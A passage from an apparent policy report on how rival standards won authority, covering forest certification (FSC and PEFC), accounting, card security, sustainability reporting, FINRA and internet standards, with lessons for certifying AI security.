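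In the United States, the Rainforest Action Network and other groups campaigned against Home Depot, the country's largest home improvement chain. In August 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to give preference to certified wood. According to press reports that Cashore and colleagues cite, the home builders Centex and Kaufman agreed in March 2000 not to buy endangered wood, and Home Depot's rival Lowe's made a similar commitment that August. A trade magazine wrote that the builders' announcements had headed off nationwide protests.

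Retailers were good targets because they were well known and had hundreds of stores to picket. They also had much less to lose than forest companies by giving in. Home Depot owned no forests, could buy similar boards from many suppliers, and could leave those suppliers to pay for most of the auditing. FSC gave such a company something specific to promise and campaigners a reason to leave it alone.

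Producers could weaken this pressure by offering a different label. A retailer's promise to prefer "certified" wood helped FSC only if the retailer meant wood certified by FSC. Cashore and colleagues cite a Vancouver business paper that reported, less than two weeks after Home Depot's announcement, that forestry firms and environmentalists had interpreted it differently. Producers also controlled the supply. As long as most of them refused to join FSC, no large chain could get enough FSC wood to fill its shelves, so even retailers that favored FSC had a reason to accept other labels.

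Producers still press buyers to treat the labels as equals. The American green building rating system LEED long favoured FSC wood, but PEFC reports that PEFC-certified wood can also earn credits under the latest version, LEED v5. PEFC's *Facts and figures* says that public purchasing policies in Britain, Germany and Japan accept its certificates too. When a buyer accepts either label, producers can choose the one that costs them less, and the buyer's demand no longer gives them a reason to prefer FSC.

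### Why FSC did better in Sweden than in Germany

Campaigners put pressure on buyers in several countries, but producers reacted very differently from place to place. *Forest certification (eco-labeling) programs and their policy-making authority* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003) compares eight regions of North America and Europe and develops seven hypotheses to explain the differences. These concern a region's place in world trade, the structure of its forest industry and its history of forestry disputes. Sweden and Germany illustrate the first two factors.

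A few large companies own much of Sweden's forest, and they export most of what they produce. In the 1990s, many of their customers were in Britain and Germany, where campaigners were pressing retailers and publishers over logging. A Swedish paper company could therefore lose a contract in London because of how it logged in northern Sweden. The large companies helped write a Swedish FSC standard, which FSC approved in 1998.

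Sweden's family owners reacted differently. They had strong associations and usually sold their timber to Swedish mills, so foreign buyers had less direct influence on them. Their associations walked out of the FSC talks in 1997, partly over the right of Sami herders to graze reindeer on private land, and then helped to found PEFC.

Small private owners were much more important in Germany. Private owners, most of them with small holdings, have nearly half of the forest there, and the states and towns have most of the rest. The private owners sold mainly to nearby mills. Their associations argued that German law already ensured good forestry and that FSC would add costs without any benefit. PEFC suited them better because it let the owners in a whole region seek certification together.

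The difference persists. In Germany in 2024, PEFC covered 79.3% of the forest and FSC 10.9%, according to the German Environment Agency's *indicator sustainable forestry*. FSC's share had just fallen because the state of Hesse withdrew its forests. In Sweden, the Swedish Forest Agency counted 14.7 million hectares of certified productive forest in 2024, 77% of it under both schemes, so FSC covered at least that share of the certified forest.

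Swedish owners are also less divided than they were in the 1990s. The large companies added PEFC, and some families accepted FSC. Companies, public bodies and other owners that are not individuals hold 10.4 million of the certified hectares, and individuals hold 4.3 million. Arithmetic shows that at least two-thirds of the first group's certified land and at least a fifth of the individuals' have both labels.

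The comparison within Sweden is especially useful because the large companies and the family owners were subject to the same laws. The large companies, which were few and depended on exports, chose FSC. The family owners, who were numerous, well organised and further from foreign customers, chose its rival, as most German owners did.

It is unclear from Sweden's case whether exports or concentration mattered more, because its forest industry had both. The American forest industry also had very large companies, but they sold mainly to American customers and had a strong association. Most of them backed SFI, so concentration alone evidently did not determine which label companies supported. British landowners exported little, but Britain imports most of its wood, so they had to compete with certified timber from countries such as Sweden. JNCC, which advises the British government on nature,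 reports that all of the country's state forests are now certified and that many woodlands have both labels.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Cashore and colleagues drew their hypotheses from the same regions the hypotheses explain, and seven factors can fit eight cases fairly easily. A stronger test would use the hypotheses to predict outcomes in countries or industries the researchers had not studied.

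### Who won?

PEFC has more forest, but FSC has more certificates among the companies that process and trade wood.

| End of 2025 | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| Certified forest | 171.4 million hectares | 296.0 million hectares |
| Change during the year | up 7.4% | down 0.4% |
| Chain-of-custody certificates | 68,037 | 13,977, covering over 33,000 companies |

The two areas cannot be added together, because some forests have both labels. This overlap was 71 million hectares in mid-2017 (PEFC, 2018) and about 95 million in mid-2020 (PEFC, 2021). The latest joint estimate, which PEFC publishes, is about 63 million for mid-2023. PEFC (2018) gave access to markets as one reason for holding both certificates.

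The later fall probably had little to do with owners choosing between the labels. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, found that the world's certified area shrank by 56 million hectares between 2022 and 2023, mainly because certificates were suspended over conflict in Europe. FAO's *Indicator 15.2.1* gives a total of 397 million hectares for 2024, counting forests with both labels only once. Comparison with the two schemes' own totals suggests that roughly 60 million hectares still had both.

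PEFC's larger area does not mean it has more authority. According to PEFC, North America has 54% of its certified forest but only 436 of its chain-of-custody certificates, or about 3%, while Europe has 28% of the forest and 80% of the certificates. A huge tract in northern Canada counts toward PEFC's area even if nobody ever puts a PEFC label on its timber. Some North American companies may use SFI's own label instead, so the certificate count probably understates demand there, but the gap is very large.

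Chain-of-custody certificates are better evidence of demand, because a company has little reason to pay for one unless it expects customers to ask. FSC has almost five times as many as PEFC, but this ratio exaggerates FSC's lead because one certificate can cover several companies. When PEFC counted companies instead, it put its share of the world's chains of custody at one-third, which is still far below the 71% of certified forest that it claims.

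Double certification makes the evidence harder to interpret. An owner with both labels may think that neither body has any special right to set the rules, and may hold both only because one customer wants FSC and another wants PEFC. The customers, rather than the owner, may be deferring to a label, but the number of certified hectares doesn't measure how many customers would refuse the alternative. A count of buyers who insist on one label and no longer make their own checks would be much better evidence of authority.

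Both labels may therefore have won authority, but with different audiences. FSC has more authority with environmental groups and buyers who worry about their reputation, while PEFC has more with small owners and much of the timber industry. Neither has persuaded most of the world's forest owners. PEFC estimates that certification covers 9% of the world's forests, and FAO found that 78% of the certified area is in Europe and North America. Although concern about tropical forests did much to start the movement, only 13.5 million of FSC's 171 million hectares are tropical.

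### What carries over to AI

Like Sweden's large forest companies, frontier AI developers are few, sell across borders, and have many corporate customers whose purchasing departments can ask for a certificate. If several big banks refused to buy from a developer without a particular security certificate, that developer would have a strong reason to get it. A standard's supporters would not have to persuade thousands of small producers, as FSC had to in Germany.

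But a small number of producers can also organise against a standard more easily. American forest companies used their association to create SFI while FSC was still new. A few AI developers could agree on their own rules at least as quickly, and offer them to buyers before a stricter standard had any support.

AI also lacks a good equivalent of Home Depot, a famous retailer that campaigners could embarrass and that could easily change suppliers. Many AI developers sell directly to their users. The closest equivalents are the cloud companies that offer models from several developers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build or invest in models, so they have more to lose from a strict standard than Home Depot did. Their customers may also find it harder to switch models than a builder would to switch pine boards. A bank, for example, may have to rewrite and retest its software.

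Another difference is that AI models change faster than forests. Trees take decades to grow, so an auditor who returns after a year sees much the same forest. A developer may replace its leading model within months, and buyers can learn little about the new model from the old one's certificate. A certificate for the developer's management would stay relevant longer, but buyers would learn less from it about the product.

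A label for secure AI would also be harder to pass along a supply chain than a forest label. A furniture factory only has to keep accurate records of its wood, because making a table doesn't change which forest the wood came from. But a secure model may stop being secure when a software company retrains it, connects it to a payment system or gives it access to customers' files, so each company in the chain would have to test the system again after its own changes.

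## Why did some financial standards prevail over their rivals?

Neither forest label drove out the other, partly because nobody could make every owner and buyer choose the same one. Finance has institutions with that kind of power. A securities regulator decides what accounts a company must publish before it can sell shares to the public, and a card network decides which shops may take its cards. One set of rules has come to dominate most or all of a market in accounting, card security, sustainability reporting and stockbroking, though for different reasons.

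### Accounting: endorsement, then law

Accounting standards specify how a company measures and reports its assets, debts and profits. Through the 1990s countries mostly set their own, and the same company's results could differ greatly from one set of rules to another. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it reported a profit of DM 615 million for the year under German rules and a loss of DM 1.8 billion under American ones. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, calls this duplicate reporting burdensome and "sometimes embarrassing" for multinational companies. Stock exchanges that wanted foreign listings also had reasons to prefer common rules, as did accounting firms and investors.

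The two main candidates were US GAAP and a set of international standards. American companies used US GAAP, which was backed by the world's largest capital market. A committee that accountants' professional bodies had founded in London in 1973 wrote the international standards but could not make anyone use them.

In May 2000 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, recommended that its members let multinational companies use 30 of the committee's standards when listing abroad. Regulators could still ask for extra information or a reconciliation with national rules, so the endorsement was not binding. But a government that wanted to adopt the standards could now cite IOSCO's approval.

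The European Commission proposed requiring the standards a month later. A 2002 law then required groups listed on EU exchanges to use them from 2005. Europe could have chosen US GAAP, which Germany already let its listed groups use, but Europeans had no say in how Americans wrote it. By then the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a body of full-time experts, had replaced the committee. Its standards are known as IFRS.

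The EU's decision gave other countries a reason to adopt IFRS, because investors and accountants would have to learn the standards anyway. By 2008 more than 85 countries required them. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the board, says more than 140 jurisdictions now use them.

Governments kept some control over the standards, however. The EU decides separately whether to adopt each new one, and in 2004 it left out parts of the standard on financial instruments. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the board took only days to relax its rules on reclassifying assets under European pressure, and it skipped its usual consultation. Of the jurisdictions that require the accounting standards, only just over a quarter help to fund the board's work (IFRS Foundation, 2025).

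The United States kept US GAAP for its own companies. Its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has accepted IFRS accounts from foreign companies since November 2007, according to McSweeney's *The Transnationalization of Financial Reporting Standards*. A year later the SEC proposed that American companies switch too from 2014, but it never required them to. A comparison by the accounting firm EY (2026) still lists significant differences between the two sets of rules, many of which come from how much specific guidance each gives.

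American companies were divided over IFRS. *Assessing the IASB* (Büthe and Mattli, 2008) found that 53% of the American finance executives who answered a survey that closed in February 2008 wanted the SEC to accept IFRS accounts from domestic companies, while 30% did not. However, 59% of those familiar with IFRS expected the costs of switching to exceed the benefits for their company. The SEC already had a national standard that investors understood and that it could influence directly, so it had less to gain from a common one than European regulators did.

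### Early and with one voice

Once governments have deferred to a single body, a company that dislikes its rules can't switch to a rival the way a German forest owner could, so it has to influence the drafts. Büthe and Mattli, two political scientists, studied who succeeds at this in the IASB, ISO and IEC, and concluded that how a country is organised matters more than how powerful it is.

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) predicts that ISO's procedure will give influence to companies whose national institutions tell them about new projects early and help them agree on a position. ISO committees settle a standard's scope first and its details later, and they don't return to earlier decisions unless a draft fails outright, so a company that hears about a project late can change only small things. ISO also works by consensus, which it defines as the absence of "sustained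 opposition", and it deals with countries rather than companies. If two American manufacturers make opposite objections, the committee cannot satisfy the United States by accepting either one.

American institutions do this badly for manufactured products. About 300 American trade associations and 130 professional societies compete to write product standards. Many depend on income from selling their standards, and they share news of international projects only with their own members. Most European countries instead have a single national body, organised much like ISO.

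In accounting, the positions are reversed, because one American body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes US GAAP, while Europe has several national boards with different traditions. The theory therefore predicts that Europeans will have more influence over product standards and Americans over accounting. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their research in The Regulatory Review, reports this pattern.

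Their evidence on products is fairly strong. They surveyed manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. 83% of European firms typically knew about a draft by the public enquiry, the last chance to change it, compared with less than 70% of American firms. Initial proposals also differed more often from American firms' existing practice than from European firms'.

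Büthe and Mattli then compared firms that were alike in other respects, including how much they exported and how costly the initial proposals would be for them. American firms were 11.5 percentage points more likely than similar European ones to take part rarely or never. While 16% of European firms often turned to their national standards body for help, only 3% of American firms did. Few firms in either group asked their governments to intervene, which counts against the view that powerful states decide the outcome. But the survey relied on companies' own accounts and did not trace whose designs ended up in the standards.

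The accounting survey, which covered 749 companies listed in the United States, Germany, France and Britain, fits the theory less well. Among companies that had tried to influence the IASB, 93% of the American companies thought comment letters were effective, but only about half of the European ones did. American companies were also about twice as likely to rate the board's accountability as good (75% versus 38%). These answers suggest that the board listened more to American companies.

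However, American companies did not hear about new standards earlier than European ones. Only 13% of American companies usually learned of them while the board was preparing its first draft, compared with 21% of European companies. By the time the board was taking comments, 56% of American companies and 67% of European ones knew about a draft. Among companies that had asked their national board for help, American ones were only slightly more likely to call this effective (64%, compared with 60% of European ones).

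This could be partly because only 18% of the American companies used IFRS. Most therefore had little reason to follow the drafts, and the American board may have argued their case without the companies noticing. Still, the survey gives much stronger evidence of greater American influence than of the proposed reason for it.

If the product findings carry over to AI, American companies could have less influence in ISO and IEC than their market share would suggest, because they divide their efforts among so many consortia. The United States has one advantage in AI that it lacked in many older industries, since its national standards body, ANSI, runs the secretariat of SC 42. That should help American companies hear about projects early, but it doesn't ensure that they agree.

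### Card security: rules enforced by contract

The payment card security standard is the closest precedent for a private AI security standard. It lists specific protections against attackers, and companies enforce it through contracts.

In 1999 Visa announced a security programme for businesses that took card payments online, and it began to apply the programme in 2001, according to the payment processor Worldpay. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon had programmes of their own. A shop that took all four cards had to satisfy four sets of rules for protecting the same kind of data, often in the same database, and many struggled to do so.

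The card networks competed for customers but gained little from competing over security rules. In 2004 they agreed on a shared set of rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In September 2006 the four American networks and Japan's JCB founded a council to maintain it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006).

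PCI DSS is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. Shops must make stored card numbers unreadable, limit which employees can see them, keep records of access and test their defences. They may not keep the card's three-digit security code once the bank has approved a payment, even encrypted. According to Wikipedia's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, the method of checking compliance depends on how many transactions a company handles. A small shop can usually fill in a questionnaire, while a large chain may have to hire an outside assessor.

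Card companies such as Visa impose the fines, not the council that maintains the standard. Suppose thieves steal card numbers from a chain of shoe shops. The chain has a contract with the bank that collects its card payments, called the acquirer, but usually not with Visa. The acquirer has a contract with Visa, whose rules hold it responsible for the security of the shops it serves, so Visa can fine the acquirer. Visa can also charge the acquirer for some of what the banks that issued the cards lose by refunding customers and replacing the cards.

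The acquirer then recovers this money from the chain, as their contract allows. It can also close the chain's account and list the chain in a database that other acquirers check before accepting a new customer. A shop that no acquirer will accept cannot take cards. American Express has direct contracts with many shops, so it can charge them without going through a bank.

Genesco, an American company that sells shoes and hats, had a security breach in 2010. Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's two banks, which recovered it from Genesco. In 2013 Genesco sued Visa, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties. It relied partly on rights it had taken over from the banks, because the banks, not Genesco, had the contracts with Visa.

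Each network gave up its own security rules but kept control of its compliance programme. According to the IT History Society, each agreed to use PCI DSS as the technical part of that programme and to recognise assessors certified by the council. PCI DSS therefore has authority in the strict sense, because each network relies on it instead of writing its own standard. Shops' compliance is much weaker evidence of authority, because a shop owner who thinks half the requirements are pointless may still follow them to keep taking cards.

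Contracts can make companies seek certification but can't make that certification reliable. Assessors found Heartland, a large American payment processor, compliant in 2008, months before it discovered that thieves had stolen data on more than 100 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in 2009, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, because a company can pass an audit and neglect its defences within months. But treating every breach as proof of non-compliance rules out using breaches as evidence that the standard is too weak.

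The card networks had good reasons to insist on security, because fraud costs their member banks money and discourages people from using cards, while shops pay for most of the precautions. A company that controls access to a market may be less willing to enforce a standard if it would have to pay for compliance itself.

### Sustainability reporting: folding rivals together

In the late 2010s, companies that wanted to tell investors about climate risk could choose from several frameworks. One came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which the world's financial regulators had set up. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board had another, and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) had written separate standards for dozens of industries. A company could have to answer three similar questions about its emissions, each in a different format.

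In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) alongside its accounting board. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board joined the foundation in January 2022, and the organisation that had taken over SASB's standards joined that August. The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, one on sustainability risks in general and one on climate. It based its climate work on the TCFD's recommendations. The task force disbanded that autumn, and the IFRS Foundation took over monitoring companies' climate reporting.

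These mergers were possible because the frameworks had much of the same content and all helped investors judge how environmental or social problems could affect a company's finances. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which remains independent, has a wider audience. Its standards cover a company's effects on people and the environment, whether or not they affect its profits. If a factory pollutes a river, the ISSB requires disclosure only when fines, lost sales or other consequences could matter to investors. GRI also asks about harm to the people downstream. The two organisations are aligning the disclosures they have in common, but a merger would force one to change its purpose.

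TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) adds two reasons for the ISSB's success. Investors already trusted the foundation because of its accounting standards, and governments could adopt the ISSB's rules without seeming to side with the United States or the EU.

IOSCO endorsed the standards in July 2023. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Inaugural Jurisdictional Guide*, IOSCO called on its members to consider how they might "adopt, apply or otherwise be informed by" them. This request is undemanding, since a regulator could meet it by reading the standards and then writing different rules.

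S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) reports that 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards on a voluntary or mandatory basis by 22 July 2026, and that 11 more planned to. The foundation's count, published earlier that year, was 40, but it included jurisdictions that were still adopting the standards or were using them in some other way.

Countries have adopted the ISSB's standards in different forms. TriplePundit found that Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore had adopted them unchanged, while Australia had removed references to industry-specific climate metrics and Jordan had made only the climate provisions mandatory. Mexico kept the text but requires outside assurance of companies' reports, which the ISSB does not. China departed furthest by also asking companies about their effects on people and the environment.

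Some governments have also retreated. Brazil, one of the first to adopt the standards, dropped its plan for mandatory reporting in June 2026. Its listed companies may now decline to use them if they explain why. South Korea, by contrast, expanded its requirement in July by lowering the asset threshold at which listed companies must start reporting in 2028 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion. It cited the effect of conflict in the Middle East on energy prices.

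The two largest Western markets, the US and the EU, have not adopted the ISSB's standards. The EU has its own, which cover a company's effects on society as well as its finances. In March 2026 it cut the number of companies that must report, and in July it revised its standards to make them more compatible with the ISSB's. But it dropped a proposal for closer alignment after French business and banking groups, among others, objected that the proposal could create two tiers of information. In the US, the SEC proposed in May 2026 to rescind its own climate rules, which had never taken effect.

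Funding is another weakness. Merging its rivals left the ISSB with fewer competitors but did not give it a dependable income. The IFRS Foundation reported in late 2025 that the funding arrangements for the ISSB's early years would end in 2026, and that its first priority was to renew or extend them. In August 2026 it announced a five-year funding plan for both its boards (IFRS Foundation, 2026).

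### Brokerage: private rules with public power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, and it writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes them.

FINRA's powers rest on federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their members under the SEC. Membership in the one that formed, FINRA's predecessor, was voluntary at first, but the law gave brokers a strong reason to join. Members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so brokers who stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public. They could still operate, and from the 1960s the SEC supervised them directly. Congress ended that option in 1983. Almost any firm that deals in shares for the public must now belong to FINRA, which took its present form in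 2007 when the brokers' association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm.

To change a rule, FINRA, a private body, must file the proposal with the SEC, a government agency. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some changes, such as those to fees, can take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative. A member that breaks a FINRA rule may face action from both organisations.

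A disciplinary case usually begins with a complaint from FINRA's enforcement staff. A panel hears it and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Expulsion puts most brokerages out of business, because the law bars expelled firms from dealing with the public. FINRA can also bar individuals from working for any member firm.

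FINRA lists 22 board seats: 10 for the industry, 11 for the public and one for its chief executive. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board may grow to 25, with the extra seats all going to the public. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small and medium-sized firms so that the largest brokerages can't take them all.

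The public governors' majority on FINRA's board is less secure than the numbers suggest, because the board appoints them from candidates chosen by its nominating committee. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* objects that many of them have had long careers in the securities industry and that few are investor advocates. PIABA's members are lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so they have an interest in a tougher FINRA. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), which considers FINRA as a model for AI, also raises the concern that public members' conflicts of interest could shift a board's priorities.

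FINRA's record is mixed. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest penalty, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. It had handled the case of Allen Stanford, whose brokerage sold fraudulent certificates of deposit, much worse. FINRA's predecessor received several credible warnings about the certificates between 2003 and 2005, but the scheme continued until 2009 and lost investors billions of dollars. A committee of FINRA's board later criticised how staff had handled the warnings. FINRA had the legal power it needed to investigate, so the failure was due to poor judgment and incompetence.

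The courts have also limited how quickly FINRA can act. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not put a firm out of business without government review.

### What can a company lose by refusing?

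The consequences of refusal separate the four sources of authority.

| Source of authority | Example | What a company can lose by refusing | Who can weaken the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' endorsement | International accounting standards | Nothing, until a government requires the standard | Each government, for its own market |
| Control of a payment system | PCI DSS | The ability to take cards | The card networks |
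| Merger of rivals | ISSB | Nothing from the merger itself | Governments that keep or create other standards |
| Delegated public power | FINRA | The right to deal with the public | Congress, the SEC and the courts |

IOSCO endorsed international accounting standards in 2000 and the ISSB's sustainability standards in 2023. After the first endorsement, an EU law made thousands of companies use the accounting standards, and more than 85 countries required them within eight years. After the second, the EU kept its own sustainability standards, and the ISSB's have been slower to become mandatory. The comparison is rough because the ISSB has had only three years and climate reporting is more politically divisive than accounting. But it suggests that an endorsement has the most effect when a large market then turns the standard into law.

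Merging AI security standards would have a similar limit. If CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance combined their guidance on agents, buyers could more easily name one document in their contracts, but nobody would have to follow it until buyers or a government required it.

PCI DSS is an attractive precedent because card networks could enforce it without a new law, by controlling access to their market. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to host AI developers or agents that failed a security test. But the card networks shared one system, and their member banks lost money when a shop was careless. A cloud company may lose little when a customer's agent pays the wrong supplier, and enforcing the rule would lose it a paying customer. It would have more reason to enforce the rule if its contracts or the law made it pay for part of the damage.

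## How did internet standards gain authority without a legal mandate?

Card networks can enforce their security rules because every shop that takes cards has signed a contract. The engineers who wrote the internet's basic standards had no contracts with users, and for several years the US government's purchasing rules favoured rival standards, but the engineers' standards still prevailed. The standards for web pages and website security also gained authority without a law behind them, though a few companies could shut out anyone who didn't follow the website security standards.

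### TCP/IP against OSI

Two computers can exchange data only if both follow the same protocol, a set of rules for formatting and handling messages. In the 1970s ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid researchers to develop a pair of protocols called TCP/IP. IP passes packets of data from one network to the next until they reach the right address, and TCP checks that all the packets have arrived and puts them in order.

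ISO worked on the alternative to TCP/IP, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, it began with a British proposal in 1977, and its supporters hoped common standards would help them compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. By the mid-1980s OSI had the support of large computer makers (including IBM), many governments and even the Defense Department, which had funded TCP/IP. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce told federal agencies to specify OSI when buying network equipment after August 1990. *GOSIP*, an analysts' report from the period, described the rule as "forcing TCP/IP into retirement".

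TCP/IP already worked, and trying it cost very little. ARPA had subsidised researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Makers of OSI equipment had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO, one at a time, and then write the software. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told IEEE Spectrum that OSI was much more complete but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and a company only had to load it.

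OSI's committees also failed to settle a basic dispute. Telephone engineers wanted a network to set up a path before sending any data, as it does for a phone call, while many computer scientists wanted each packet to travel separately. OSI included both options, so two products could follow OSI and still be unable to communicate.

TCP/IP benefited from network effects, which make a network more useful to each member as others join. Chiappa, a participant, called TCP/IP's head start in users "really a Big Deal" in *OSI* (2013), a comment on IEEE Spectrum's history. According to *The Business of Internetworking* (2022), start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco then met rapidly rising demand from large organisations connecting their networks.

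ARPA forced some of the first users of TCP/IP to adopt it. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. ARPA could do this because it paid for the network, but it had no such power over the companies that chose TCP/IP later.

### Why the purchasing rule failed

The American rule governed what agencies bought, but it did not make them convert their existing systems or use OSI exclusively. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* describes agencies that faced a shortage of OSI products and a confusing choice of OSI protocols, and kept buying TCP/IP. In 1987 even the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit that existed to test and promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for its internal network because its supplier did not yet support OSI.

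An agency could therefore buy OSI software to satisfy the rule and run its network on TCP/IP. In 1994 Tech Monitor reported that observers believed agencies had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought under the rule. This evidence is anecdotal, but if true, it is an extreme case of adoption without authority.

The government had by then asked a panel to investigate why TCP/IP was still spreading. Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, welcomed the panel's draft advice to treat internet standards as equal to those from recognised international bodies. Bradner was not neutral, having helped run the organisation that wrote the internet standards, but the government largely agreed. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify OSI. Purchasing rules for AI could fail in the same way if agencies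 can buy a compliant product and use another.

### Rough consensus and running code

Bradner's organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), maintains the TCP/IP standards. It has no formal members and takes no votes. In 1992 the engineer Dave Clark summed up its method as "rough consensus and running code".

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that rough consensus depends on whether a working group has answered the objections to a proposal, not on how many people support it. If five engineers show that a design will fail on slow connections and nobody can answer them, the chair should not declare consensus, even if a hundred others are in favour. If the five only find another design more elegant, and the group has considered this and has good reasons to keep the first, the chair can go ahead without them, though they may appeal. To get a sense of the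 room without counting hands, a chair may ask each side to hum. The method relies heavily on the chair's judgement, and Resnick complains that many groups had come to treat it as a kind of voting.

"Running code" means that practical experience counts for more than a theoretical design. *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) requires a protocol to be in widespread use, with at least two independent versions of the software that work together, before it can receive the IETF's highest status, "Internet Standard". A protocol therefore gets this status only after people have adopted it. ISO, by contrast, published its OSI standards before many products existed.

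IEEE Spectrum blames OSI's failure partly on its openness, since any interested party could join the committees and delay them. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, quotes a summary of the historian Andrew Russell's similar argument that the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. Greater openness therefore does not explain TCP/IP's success. In Suchman's terms, OSI arguably had the better claim to moral legitimacy, but TCP/IP had much more pragmatic legitimacy because it solved problems that users already had.

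### How browser makers took over HTML

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintained HTML, the language for writing web pages. In the early 2000s, it planned to move to a stricter language, XHTML. A browser was supposed to show an error instead of the page if even one tag was missing, and a great many existing pages contained such mistakes.

In 2004 people from the browser makers Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed WHATWG to extend the existing HTML instead. *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (Tsai, 2019) quotes a news report that gives the W3C's slow pace as another reason. The founders could not impose their version at first, because most people used Microsoft's Internet Explorer. But site owners did not have to change their old pages, which would still work, and browser makers could add the new features one at a time.

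The W3C gave up control of HTML to WHATWG in stages. Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019) recounts that the W3C agreed to work with WHATWG in 2006 and closed its own XHTML 2 group in 2009. The two organisations separated again in 2012 and edited different versions of HTML. WHATWG adopted a patent policy before the two sides began negotiating, and in 2019 the W3C announced that having two versions was "generally harmful for the community" and that WHATWG would maintain the only one, a "living standard" that its editors update continually. The W3C still helps to improve WHATWG's text and can endorse snapshots of it, but a W3C notice now directs readers to that text and says that it "obsoletes all other previously-published HTML specifications".

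Authority over HTML passed from the W3C to browser makers because their software determined how pages appeared on screen. When the W3C's specification and the main browsers differed, web developers had to follow the browsers or leave visitors with a broken page. By 2019 the W3C was also deferring to the browser makers, much as each card network had given up its own security rules for a shared standard.

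### How browsers enforce the rules for web certificates

When a customer visits a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. To make this possible, the bank proves to a certificate issuer that it controls the web address, and the issuer signs a certificate that states the address and an expiry date. On each visit, the browser checks the address, expiry date and signature, and confirms that the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. If any check fails, the browser shows the customer a full-page warning.

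Certificate issuers and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, which calls itself a "voluntary gathering". A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers. The Forum cannot remove an issuer from a browser's list of trusted issuers. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each make that decision for their own products, and their conditions include the Forum's rules.

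In June 2024 Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest issuers. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) attributes the decision to six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve. Chrome would show visitors a warning on any site with an Entrust certificate issued after 11 November. Older certificates would work until they expired, so site owners had time to move to another issuer. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, had reported hours before Google's announcement that Mozilla and others were also dissatisfied with Entrust.

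Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive as saying that the events had "no security implications". Google's notice does not name any website that attackers had impersonated. But Google could stop trusting Entrust's certificates without proving harm or waiting for the Forum to vote. Entrust could not appeal to a regulator, whereas an expelled American brokerage can. Entrust was still voting in the Forum five months after Chrome's deadline.

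Browser makers have also prevailed over issuers as a group. For years the two sides disagreed about how long a certificate should last. A certificate records who controlled an address on the day of issue, so if the address is later sold, the previous owner may still be able to impersonate the site. Issuers can cancel certificates, but browsers cannot check for cancellations reliably. A shorter lifetime limits the danger, but it means more frequent renewals for site owners and more work for issuers.

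| Vote on shorter lifetimes | Issuers | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 for, 24 against, 3 abstaining | 2 for, 2 against | Failed |
| 2019 | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstaining | 7 for | Failed |
| 2025 | 25 for, 5 abstaining | 4 for | Passed |

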